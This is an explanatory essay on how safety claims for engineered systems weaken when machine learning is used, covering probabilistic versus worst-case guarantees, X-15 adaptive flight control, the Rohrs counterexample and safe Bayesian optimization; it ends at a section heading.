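# How safety guarantees change when engineering fields adopt machine learning

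## What a safety guarantee says and how it can weaken

A safety-critical system, such as an airliner's flight controls or a car's brakes, is one whose failure can injure people, destroy property or harm the environment. Engineers must give regulators and the public a reason to believe that such a system is safe enough, and the kind of reason varies by field. A control engineer may prove that an aircraft stays stable in every gust up to a stated strength. A software team may instead show that it followed a prescribed process and that its program passed a long series of tests.

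Many of these fields now use machine learning to build *learned components*, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting data rather than from rules a designer wrote. One example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Learned components can do things that nobody knows how to program by hand, but they change what engineers can claim. A designer who proves that a property holds for every condition in a stated set has a *worst-case guarantee*. For a learned component, the claim is often about a probability, an average or a run of successful tests instead. Engineers tend to keep using words such as "safe", "stable" and "verified", so readers may not notice that the claim has changed.

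Older systems also carried risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system as safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates, and that level can differ between the commercial and military use of the same aircraft. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains after all the safety measures. A safety claim is useful to the extent that people can learn from it how large the residual risk is and under what conditions.

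### Six parts of a claim

When a sensor reports a stationary obstacle ahead, a car's braking controller must stop the car and leave a gap of at least 2 metres. A brochure or an abstract might say only that "the controller keeps a safe gap", which is too vague to check. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) asks developers to state the properties they promise, the assumptions about the environment on which the promise depends, and the level of dependability, with evidence for all of it. If the object of the claim and the conditions of use are listed separately, a claim has six parts, counting the evidence. Each part can weaken while the sentence in the brochure stays the same.

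| Part of the claim | A strong version | A weaker version behind the same sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Object: what the claim describes | The closed loop, meaning controller and car analysed together over time | The software alone, or a simplified model of the car |
| Property | The gap never falls below 2 m | The software commands full braking whenever the measured gap is short |
| Operating domain: the conditions in which the system is meant to work | Dry roads by day and night, at up to 25 m/s (90 km/h) | The daylight roads on which the developer collected data |
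| Strength | Always | With probability 0.999, or on average, or in every test so far |
| Assumptions | The brakes slow the car by at least 6 m/s², at most 0.2 s after the sensor's report | The same, and the sensor never misses an obstacle |
| Evidence | A proof, plus measurements that support its assumptions | A set of simulation runs |

A worst-case guarantee for this controller follows from basic physics. A car at speed *v* covers *v* × 0.2 metres before the brakes engage and then *v*²/(2 × 6) metres while slowing. At 25 m/s that makes 5 + 52.1 = 57.1 metres. If the sensor reports the obstacle at 60 metres or more, the car stops with at least 2.9 metres to spare. Any lower speed, shorter delay or stronger braking leaves a larger gap, so this one calculation covers the whole range. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 83 metres and the car hits an obstacle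 reported at 60 metres. The proof is still correct, but its assumption that the car can brake at 6 m/s² no longer holds.

If a neural network that recognises obstacles in camera images replaces the sensor, the same two lines of the argument still hold, including the premise that the sensor reports every obstacle at 60 metres or more. But the evidence for that premise is now how often the network succeeded on test images, so the conclusion is no stronger than those tests.

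The guaranteed property can be wrong as easily as the assumptions. A *specification* states precisely what a system must or must not do, and it can differ from what people want. The National Research Council committee gives the example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy wind in September 1993. Its software blocked reverse thrust until both main landing gears were under compression, which the designers had taken as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. The software met its specification, but the designers had wanted to block reverse thrust only in the air, and nobody had made sure that the specification did this.

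Operating domains change when engineers reuse a component. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was dependable on that rocket but failed catastrophically on Ariane 5, where its assumptions about flight conditions no longer held. The object of a guarantee changes whenever someone edits the code. The National Research Council committee therefore treated a modified system as a new system, whose evidence developers must examine again. That rule is awkward for developers who retrain a network every few weeks, because they would have to re-examine the evidence each time.

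### From "always" to "on average"

Of the six parts, strength is the easiest to write down exactly. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a survey of learning methods for robot control, sorts the field's guarantees into three safety levels. The survey describes a robot by its state *x*ₖ at time step *k* (for the car, position and speed), the command *u*ₖ that the controller sends, and a disturbance *w*ₖ that the controller does not choose, such as a gust or a slippery patch. A constraint function *c*ₖ is zero or negative when the robot is safe. For the braking controller, *c*ₖ is 2 metres minus the current gap.

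Safety level III, the strongest, guarantees the constraint at every time step:

*c*ₖ(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *w*ₖ) ≤ 0 for all *k* from 0 to *N*.

Safety level II guarantees it with a probability of at least *p*, where *p* lies between 0 and 1:

Pr( *c*ₖ(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *w*ₖ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ *p* for all *k* from 0 to *N*.

Safety level I only encourages the robot to respect the constraint. One way is to permit a violation of size *ε* and charge for it:

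*c*ₖ(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *w*ₖ) ≤ *ε*, with *ε* ≥ 0 and a penalty that is zero only when *ε* = 0.

Another way, which the survey also places at level I, is to bound the expected total over a whole run:

E[ *c*₀ + *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ₋₁ ] ≤ *d*, where *n* is the number of steps and *d* is a threshold the designer picks.

The worst-case guarantee for the braking controller is at level III and requires a bound on the disturbance. If an engineer describes braking strength by a bell curve, which has no lowest value, a small chance of very weak brakes always remains, so the most anyone can prove is level II. The claim drops a level because the description of the world has become more realistic, even though the controller is unchanged.

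A *probabilistic guarantee* is a proof that, under stated assumptions, the gap holds with at least a stated probability. The level II formula applies to each time step separately. If *p* is 0.999 and a stop takes 100 steps, the chance of a violation somewhere in the stop could be as high as 100 × 0.001, or one in ten. "Safe with probability 99.9%" could refer to each step, each stop or the life of the car, and the guarantee is much stronger when it covers a longer period.

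A bound on the average permits even more. For example, a designer might count 1 for each step with a gap under 2 metres and 0 for every other step, and require an expected total of at most 0.1 per stop. A controller that has no violations in 99 stops out of 100 and violates the gap for ten steps in the remaining one meets this bound exactly, even if that one stop ends in a collision. The bound is weaker still if the designer uses the raw constraint value instead of the 0-or-1 count, because a generous gap early in the stop gives negative numbers that cancel a later violation. The proof of such a bound may be as rigorous as any at level III, but it guarantees something that passengers care about less.

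Brunke and colleagues add that a guarantee at any level can come only from the assumptions and structure in the mathematical problem statement. A level III proof from a poor model can be less useful in practice than a level II proof from a good one, so the levels do not rank real systems by safety.

### What a clean test record supports

The fourth form of the braking claim is that the gap never fell below 2 metres in 3,000 test stops. This is an *empirical claim*, which rests on observed behaviour rather than proof.

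Suppose each stop fails independently with the same unknown probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* stops is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence rules out every value of *p* for which a clean record would have been a stroke of luck with a chance below 5%. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Surgeons use it too. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged doctors to remember it whenever a colleague reports a complication rate of zero, and stated the rule for *n* above 30.

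For the car, 3,000 test stops without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in 1,000 per stop. This resembles the level II guarantee of 0.999, but it adds a second probability, because the 95% describes the inference from the tests rather than the car. The rule holds only if the test stops resemble the stops that drivers will make, the controller does not change during or after the tests, and the testers notice every failure.

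The same argument works for running time. If failures arrive at a constant rate, *T* hours without a failure support the claim that the rate is below about 3/*T* per hour. A target of one failure per billion hours, a common order of magnitude for the most critical functions, therefore requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A million cars driving day and night would log those hours in about four months, but a fleet that size would already be in public use and no longer a test.

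### Why testing stops short of a billion hours

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined whether any statistical method could avoid this arithmetic, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours. A single copy of a system that met this target would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With ten copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114,000 years on average, and budgets rarely cover more than ten copies.

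One candidate was the *reliability growth model*, which extrapolates from the bugs that testers have found and fixed. Butler and Finelli applied a simple version to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, removing six bugs had cut the chance of failure per input from 0.98 to below 0.001. But a flight system that reads ten inputs a second must fail on fewer than about three inputs in 10¹⁵. Even if the trend held, finding just the last bug that had to be removed to reach that rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

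Redundancy was the more attractive idea, because it works well for hardware. Three teams each write a version of the program, and the system uses the majority result. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the versions fail independently, two of them fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. But the failures are often not independent, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Testers also can't confirm independence at the failure rates that matter. Butler and Finelli gave the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures,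 and the testers would conclude that the system was several hundred times more reliable than it is.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar result by a different route, treating the question as one of rational belief. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failure should give it a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of surviving another *t* hours. This probability is one half when *t* equals *t*₀, so the observer needs to see a billion failure-free hours to give the program an even chance of surviving a billion more. A strong prior belief could make up for a shorter test, but it would have to supply nearly all the confidence. To end up with a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand-hour test, the observer must more or less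 believe in that figure at the outset.

A good track record is weaker support for such a belief than it sounds. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its projects, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the eleventh product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target.

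These are limits on what engineers can know, and software this reliable may still exist. The limits also vary by system. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a day, and that testers can exercise ten times a second, needs only 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target. This does not help with a flight control system, which reads ten or more inputs every second. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests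 possible, and that the doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that judges each test result could be trusted. Their basic message still stood, and some targets had become stricter. The requirement for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was at most one failure in 10 million demands; for a newer British design it was at most one in a billion.

### How engineers accepted software anyway

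*Formal verification* means proving, by mathematical or automated means, that a model of a system meets its specification. It avoids the counting problem because a proof covers all inputs at once. Its value depends on the *soundness* of the verifier, meaning that everything it reports as proved is true. An unsound verifier can pass a faulty design. Even a sound verifier proves things only about a formal description, which may not match the product, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993. The dispute over the proof of the VIPER microprocessor was partly about this gap. A bridge builder can allow for such a mismatch by making the beams thicker than the calculation requires, but software has no obvious equivalent. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but judged that no problem qualified at the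 time. By 2011 the tools had improved, but they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

Conventional safety-critical software was therefore seldom fully proved, and regulators mostly accepted it on process, review and testing. In civil aviation, the limit for airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours left out software faults. Separate rules for aviation software prescribed good development practice instead of a numerical error rate, on the grounds that no available method could produce a trustworthy rate. Britain's nuclear regulator told designers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed them towards separate backup systems.

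Following prescribed practices may well produce good software, but it does not establish what the software's failure rate will be. Some standards nevertheless pair their strictest procedures with a figure of less than one failure per billion hours. The National Research Council committee wrote that such claims have "no scientific basis". It wanted developers to state what their product will do and then argue, from evidence about the product itself, that it does so.

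An argument of that kind is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for equipment projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), ties the argument to "a given application in a given environment" and allows test results, analysis, operating history and expert judgement as evidence. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the idea to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. A safety case can combine a proof about one part of a system with test statistics about another, which makes it well suited to learned components but also makes it easy to include a weak step among strong ones.

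Learned components make all of these methods harder to apply. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, a 5% error rate counts as excellent, and the National Academies committee considered it essentially impossible to get from there to one failure in a billion by statistical learning alone. Mathematical bounds on a trained model's errors exist, but they rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice. Formal verification is also difficult, because nobody knows how to write a formal specification of "there is a car in this picture". The committee concluded that engineers have to fall back on testing, including tests of how well the data cover the operating domain.

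How much a field gives up when it adopts machine learning depends on what guarantees it had before. An avionics team that adopts a neural network loses the ability to trace each line of code to a written requirement, but it never had a proven failure rate. Control engineers had a stronger guarantee to lose. Brunke and colleagues describe robust control as guaranteeing stability for every disturbance within a known bound, mostly for systems with linear equations. This is a worst-case guarantee, but it applies to a model of the machine.

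## Adaptive flight control, from the X-15 to neural networks on the F-15

An autopilot steadies an aircraft by feedback. When the nose pitches up, the autopilot moves the tail surfaces to push it back down. The *gain* is the number of degrees the surfaces move for each degree per second of rotation. A high gain gives tight control, but the surfaces always respond a little late. At some frequency the delay is half a cycle, so each correction pushes the same way as the motion it should oppose. If the gain is high enough at that frequency, the aircraft oscillates.

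In a fixed-gain design, an engineer can calculate how far the gain is from the point where the loop becomes unstable. A gain margin of 2 gives a modest worst-case guarantee that the loop stays stable for every aircraft that matches the model except that its controls are up to twice as effective. If the equations are linear, this holds for any gust or pilot command.

The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968, was hard to control with one set of gains. Its tail surfaces were effective in dense air but had almost no effect at the edge of space, so a gain that suited one condition was badly wrong for the other. Two of the three X-15s had fixed gains that the pilot could select. The third, the X-15-3, carried the MH-96, a "self-adaptive" system from Minneapolis-Honeywell that adjusted its gains automatically in flight.

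### How the MH-96 set its gain

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the mechanism. In pitch and roll, a simple model converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation. The system multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rates by the gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. Meanwhile, a circuit called the gain changer raised the gain until a small sustained oscillation (a *limit cycle*) appeared, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size.

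Since the gain came from flight data, the MH-96 was an early and very small learned component. It had almost no gain margin by design. Safety depended on the gain changer detecting oscillation and reducing the gain in time, and nobody had proved that it always would.

The evidence was empirical, and much of it was good. The MH-96 met every requirement of its performance specification in acceptance tests and flew 65 times. Pilots rated it about equal to the fixed-gain system in dense air and better in thin air, especially during re-entry. In the simulator, it kept the X-15 flyable even with aerodynamic properties that made the unaided aircraft uncontrollable. The fixed-gain system also had problems, and on one flight it caused a structural vibration in the tail.

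But the flight records also showed the gain drifting above and below its critical value. Slack in the mechanical linkage could hide the oscillation, so the gain stayed at its maximum as the air grew denser during re-entry. A large pilot command could also hide the oscillation by saturating the electronics, and the gain changer then raised the gain further. The loop became unstable, and the oscillation grew until the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and on two flights the pitch axis took all the available control and briefly left the pilot with none in roll.

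### The loss of X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams's X-15 dropped from a B-52 carrier aircraft at 45,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives the timeline to the second. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip pod began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on for the flight computer and the instruments, the pitch and roll dampers disengaged, and the aircraft's heading drifted to the right. Ground control kept telling Adams that the flight looked good.

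At 10:33:39 Adams reported that the aircraft seemed "squirrelly", and 22 seconds later he said it was in a spin. It came out of the spin after three turns, upside down in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

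The adaptive system did harm before the spin as well as after it. Barshi and colleagues list its gain design as a contributing factor, because a failure in the system could interfere with the pilot's control of the aircraft, and they conclude that Adams had no reliable control during the electrical disturbance. The disturbance came from the experiment rather than the MH-96. The experiment's commercial motor arced in thin air, where nobody had tested it. The experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and according to NASA (2015) the team assumed that it would be safe in all flight conditions. Barshi and colleagues say that management should have required such a test, and that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams to the malfunctions. They add that his main attitude instrument had two display modes, which he seems to have confused, and that he did not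 disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control of the thrusters. They judge that he would very likely have survived if ground control had aborted the mission, and that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the limit cycle.

They attribute the break-up to the loads from the limit cycle. The 1971 report gives a slightly different account, in which the saturated system could not damp the motions left over from the spin, and these persisted until the structure failed. In both accounts, the MH-96 prevented Adams from recovering after the spin had ended.

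Engineers knew before the crash that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near maximum gain, but they considered this harmless when they looked at the control system on its own. Forty-seven years later, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) set out to resolve the remaining questions in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*. They explained the limit cycle with describing functions, an approximate method for predicting oscillation in nonlinear loops. Engineers already had this method in the 1960s. Jeb Orr told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the limit cycle.

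In a 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked how a modern adaptive controller would have performed. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. Under the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, spun and went into a limit cycle. Their own controller, which they called "provably correct", recovered from the same fault. They concluded that all 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with modern controllers.

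That conclusion goes well beyond the proof. The 80% loss is a guess at what the fault did to the controls, and the simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, although the real one did. The design equations account for a limit on how far the control surfaces can move, but the limit that mattered in NASA's records was on how fast they could move. A better control law also could not have fixed the pilot's instruments or made ground control abort. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) were more cautious when they returned to the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*. They described how events "might have led" to the crash, and they named their controller after its technical features.

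### What the proofs of about 1980 established

By then, adaptive control had long had a theory. In 1958 Whitaker, Yamron and Kezer at MIT proposed *model-reference adaptive control*, in which a controller adjusts its gains until the system responds as a chosen model does. In the 1970s researchers looked for update rules for such controllers that they could prove stable. A simple case has a plant (the system under control) with output *y*, a command *r*, and a reference model whose output *y*ₘ is the response the designer wants. The controller and its update rule are

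*u* = *k*ᵣ*r* − *Ky*,  *e* = *y* − *y*ₘ,  d*k*ᵣ/d*t* = −*re*,  d*K*/d*t* = *ye*,

where *u* is the signal to the plant, *e* is the error, and *k*ᵣ and *K* are the two gains that adapt. When the output is too high, the rule reduces the response to the command and strengthens the feedback.

Between 1978 and 1980, several groups proved *global asymptotic stability* for schemes of this kind, meaning that the error shrinks to zero from any starting point, even though the designer does not know the plant's coefficients. In theory, this guarantee was stronger than a gain margin, which covers only plants close to the model.

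The proofs had conditions, however, which Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) list in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The designer must know an upper limit on the order of the plant's equations and the plant's exact *relative degree*, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between the control signal and the output. Knowing the relative degree lets the designer keep the lag in a key part of the loop to 90 degrees or less at every frequency. The theory also left out disturbances. No real machine meets these conditions, because every structure flexes and every actuator has small extra lags that engineers leave out of the model.

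### The Rohrs counterexample

Charles Rohrs tested what happens without the conditions in his doctoral work at MIT. One of his co-authors, Lena Valavani, had helped to write two of the proofs. The designer in their example believes that the plant is 2/(*s* + 1), a single lag of one second in the notation of control theory. The real plant is

2/(*s* + 1) × 229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229).

The second factor is a fast, well-damped response. For signals that vary at 1 radian per second, it changes the amplitude by less than half a percent, so few engineers would bother to model it. But at 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second), the two factors together delay the signal by half a cycle.

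With the single lag alone, the loop stays stable however large the feedback gain *K* is. With the second factor, the standard stability test gives a limit of about *K* = 17. The simulations started at *K* = 0.65, where a fixed-gain controller would have had a gain margin of 26.

The update rule can use up that margin. Suppose that the command is zero and a constant disturbance *d* is added to the measured output. The feedback reduces the measured value to *d*/(1 + 2*K*), but never to zero. The rule treats this remainder as an error to be removed and keeps raising the gain:

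d*K*/d*t* = *d*²/(1 + 2*K*)².

For *d* = 3, *K* reaches 17 after about 800 seconds. In the simulation, the output looked settled for a long time while *K* grew, and then the system went unstable. A smaller disturbance only delays the instability. Rohrs and colleagues point out that the time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance, so halving the disturbance makes it take four times as long.

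A sinusoidal disturbance, such as mains hum at 60 cycles per second, has the same effect, because it appears in both *y* and *e*, and the product of two sine waves in step has a positive average. With a constant command of 2.0, a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8*t* made the system drift slowly into instability, and so did sinusoids at every other frequency the team tried.

Instability can also come from the command. A command of 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t* destabilised the system within 20 seconds, while both gains were still well inside the range that would be stable if held constant. The adaptation had become an amplifier at the one frequency where the plant's delay makes corrections reinforce errors. A slightly larger sinusoid at 8 radians per second did no harm.

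The example violates the theorems' conditions, so it did not refute them, but it showed that they did not support the use readers had in mind. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, concluded that engineers could not use any of the algorithms with confidence in practice. The 1985 version limited this conclusion to the algorithms as published, and recommended them only where a known stable backup controller or some other "safety net" could take over.

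The journal printed a reply by Karl Johan Åström, whose self-tuning regulator was among the schemes criticized. He argued that the trouble came from poor data. A constant command carries only enough information to determine one gain, so when the rule adjusts two, they can drift along a line of equally good pairs. A slow sinusoidal command determines both if it is large enough, and a controller can stop adapting when the signals are uninformative, advice he summed up as "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues accepted that richer commands could help, but warned that such a system may tolerate only extremely small modelling errors.

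Researchers had noticed the gap quickly. Rohrs presented early simulations in 1980, the same year several of the proofs appeared, although the journal article did not appear until September 1985. Åström recalled lively conference sessions in between and thanked Rohrs, then a young PhD, for challenging "the adaptive establishment."

### Repairing the update rule

Researchers responded with *robust adaptive laws*, which change the update rule so that the gains cannot drift without limit. Three changes became standard.

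| Change | What the rule does | What the designer must supply | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Stops adapting while the error is below a threshold | A bound on the error that disturbances can cause | Errors below the threshold remain |
| Leakage | Constantly pulls each gain back towards zero or another preset value | The strength of the pull | The gains miss their ideal values even when there is no disturbance |
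| Projection | Stops each gain at the edge of a preset range | A range that contains good gains and excludes dangerous ones | Drift continues up to the edge |

In Rohrs's example, a designer could use projection to cap *K* at 10, which would stop the slow drift before it reaches 17. Choosing the cap requires some knowledge of the fast dynamics, though. The cap also does not by itself prevent the instability that arises inside the stable range, and ruling that out requires a further proof.

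The typical theorem for these laws states that every signal stays bounded if the disturbances are bounded and the neglected dynamics are small enough. It no longer guarantees that the error shrinks to zero, but real machines can satisfy its assumptions, so an engineer has more reason to rely on it than on the 1980 result.

"Small enough" was hard to quantify. According to an MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, researchers laid the foundations in the early 1980s, but practically meaningful stability margins remained an open problem. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) also places guaranteed robustness margins much later than the first repairs. In 2011, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics without restricting the plant's starting state (*Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive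 Control*). Their result covers linear plants whose properties stay constant and whose states the controller can all measure. That roughly describes an aircraft in steady cruise, but not an X-15 re-entering the atmosphere.

### Neural networks on the F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, which flew on a modified F-15, had many more adjustable numbers. It was designed to keep an aircraft controllable after damage or a failure. The underlying controller used a stored model of the aircraft to work out which control surface movements would produce the desired response. If a surface jammed, that model was wrong. A neural network then adjusted its weights in flight, using the difference between the desired and actual response, and added a correction to the commands.

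Proofs for neural controllers of this kind resemble those for the robust adaptive laws. They bound the error and the weights if the network can represent the mismatch between model and aircraft closely enough. That condition is hard to check for unforeseen damage, which the system was meant to handle.

NASA therefore relied on restricting the experiment. It planned ground tests first, then flights in a limited envelope (a restricted range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres), with simulated failures instead of real ones. The network ran on a separate research processor that had no duplicate, and the experimental system could disengage in flight. This resembled the safety net that Rohrs and colleagues had asked for. In its fact sheet, NASA said the tests were "expected to prove the performance" of the technology, but a limited set of flights could support only an empirical claim.

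Pilots flew the aircraft with and without adaptation. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes one series of flights, in which the software froze one of the two stabilators, the tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. A pitch command then produced only half the usual effect, along with an unwanted roll. *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* (Bosworth) describes another series, in which a change to the feedback that drives the small forward wings made the aircraft less stable. Adaptation improved the stability margins in that case.

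Bosworth reported in a slide summary of the programme that the weights moved in the right direction and that turbulence and sensor noise did not disrupt the learning. The only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs. The destabilised aircraft was more stable than the aerodynamic model had predicted, so the test was milder than intended and the team began making it harsher.

With the stabilator frozen, the network's adaptation introduced a tendency to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and enlarge the motion. Bosworth noted that the pilots' own adaptation interacted with the network's. A proof about only the network and the aircraft would not have covered this, because the pilot is also part of the closed loop. The problem appeared during test flights, and the team began work on an improved network.

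For its Space Launch System rocket, NASA chose a far simpler form of adaptation. A fixed-gain controller steers the rocket. An adaptive part makes the controller more responsive when the rocket strays too far from its commanded attitude, and less responsive when unwanted frequencies appear, much as the MH-96's gain changer did. NASA says the design has direct ties to classical stability margins. In 2013, engineers tested it on an F/A-18 fighter over more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's flight.

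## Safe Bayesian optimization and the constants its proof needs

An adaptive controller changes its gains while the machine runs. Engineers can instead tune a controller in separate trials, where they run the machine with one setting, score the result and then try another. Each trial takes time and wears the machine, and a bad setting can wreck it. For example, a drone may oscillate and crash if its gain is too high. The engineer therefore needs a method that finds a good setting in a few dozen trials and tries only safe settings.

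*Bayesian optimization* is a family of methods for finding the best input to an unknown function in few trials. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to choose the next trial. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that used Bayesian optimization on real hardware. The earliest hardware application it cites, from 2007, tuned a robot's gait.

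Basic Bayesian optimization may try a dangerous setting if its model predicts that the setting could perform well. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a version proven to avoid such settings with high probability. A year later, Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues brought the idea to control engineering, where it became popular.

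### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

Let *x* be a setting, *f*(*x*) its true performance and *h* the lowest acceptable performance. A setting is safe if *f*(*x*) ≥ *h*. The engineer does not know *f*, and each trial measures *f*(*x*) with some noise. SafeOpt needs at least one setting that the engineer already knows is safe. It also needs a *Lipschitz constant* *L*, an upper limit on how much performance can change per unit of change in the setting. Each round has four steps.

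1. SafeOpt fits a *Gaussian process* to the trials so far. For every setting, this model gives a predicted performance *μ*(*x*) and a standard deviation *σ*(*x*), which is small near settings already tried and larger elsewhere. The model depends on a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the performance of two settings should be related, given the distance between them.
2. It draws a confidence band from *μ*(*x*) − *βσ*(*x*) to *μ*(*x*) + *βσ*(*x*).
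3. It enlarges the safe set, using the lower edge of the band. If the lower edge at a safe setting is 5, *h* is 3 and *L* is 4, performance cannot fall below 3 within a distance of 0.5, so all settings within that distance join the set.
4. Within the safe set, it considers the settings that might be the best and those that might help to enlarge the set. It tries the one with the widest band.

The theorem states that, under its assumptions,

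Pr( *f*(*x*ₜ) ≥ *h* for every trial *t* ) ≥ 1 − *δ*,

where the engineer chooses *δ*. This is a probabilistic guarantee, and a strong one, because it covers the whole run and not each trial separately. The theorem adds that SafeOpt will eventually come as close as the engineer likes to the best setting that it can reach safely.

The proof shows that the band contains the true function everywhere, at all times, with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The safety claim depends on *β* because, if the band is too narrow, its lower edge can lie above the true performance, and SafeOpt can then admit an unsafe setting to the safe set.

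### Computing β

Sui and colleagues took their formula from earlier work on Gaussian processes. They write the half-width of the band as √*β* × *σ*, with

*β*ₜ = 2*B* + 300 *γ*ₜ ln³(*t*/*δ*).

Here *γ*ₜ measures how much *t* trials can reveal about the function. The function's norm measures its size and roughness, and *B* is an upper bound on the square of that norm. For trial 20, with *δ* = 0.01, *B* = 100 and *γ* as low as 1, *β* is about 132,000. The band then extends 363 standard deviations in each direction, so SafeOpt would hardly ever certify a new setting.

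Tighter formulas exist. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use one that follows from results in a doctoral thesis of 2012. The half-width is now simply *βσ*, and *B* bounds the norm itself:

*β* = *B* + (*R*/√*λ*) × √( ln det(*I* + *K*/*λ*) − 2 ln *δ* ).

*R* is an upper bound on the size of the noise, *λ* is the noise variance used in the model, *I* is the identity matrix, and *K* is the matrix of kernel values for every pair of settings tried so far.

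Suppose that *R*, *λ* and *δ* are all 0.01, the kernel equals 1 at distance zero, and there have been 20 trials. The factor *R*/√*λ* is 0.1, the determinant term is at most 20 × ln 101 = 92.3, and −2 ln *δ* is 9.2. The second part of the formula is therefore at most 0.1 × √101.5, or about 1.0, so *β* is at most 11.0 if *B* = 10 and 21.0 if *B* = 20.

Nearly all of *β* comes from *B*, so doubling *B* nearly doubles the width of the band. If the model predicts that a setting will perform 1 unit above the threshold, the band's lower edge is above the threshold only when *σ* is below 0.09 for *B* = 10, or below 0.05 for *B* = 20. The engineer has to choose *B* before the first trial.

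### Why nobody knows B

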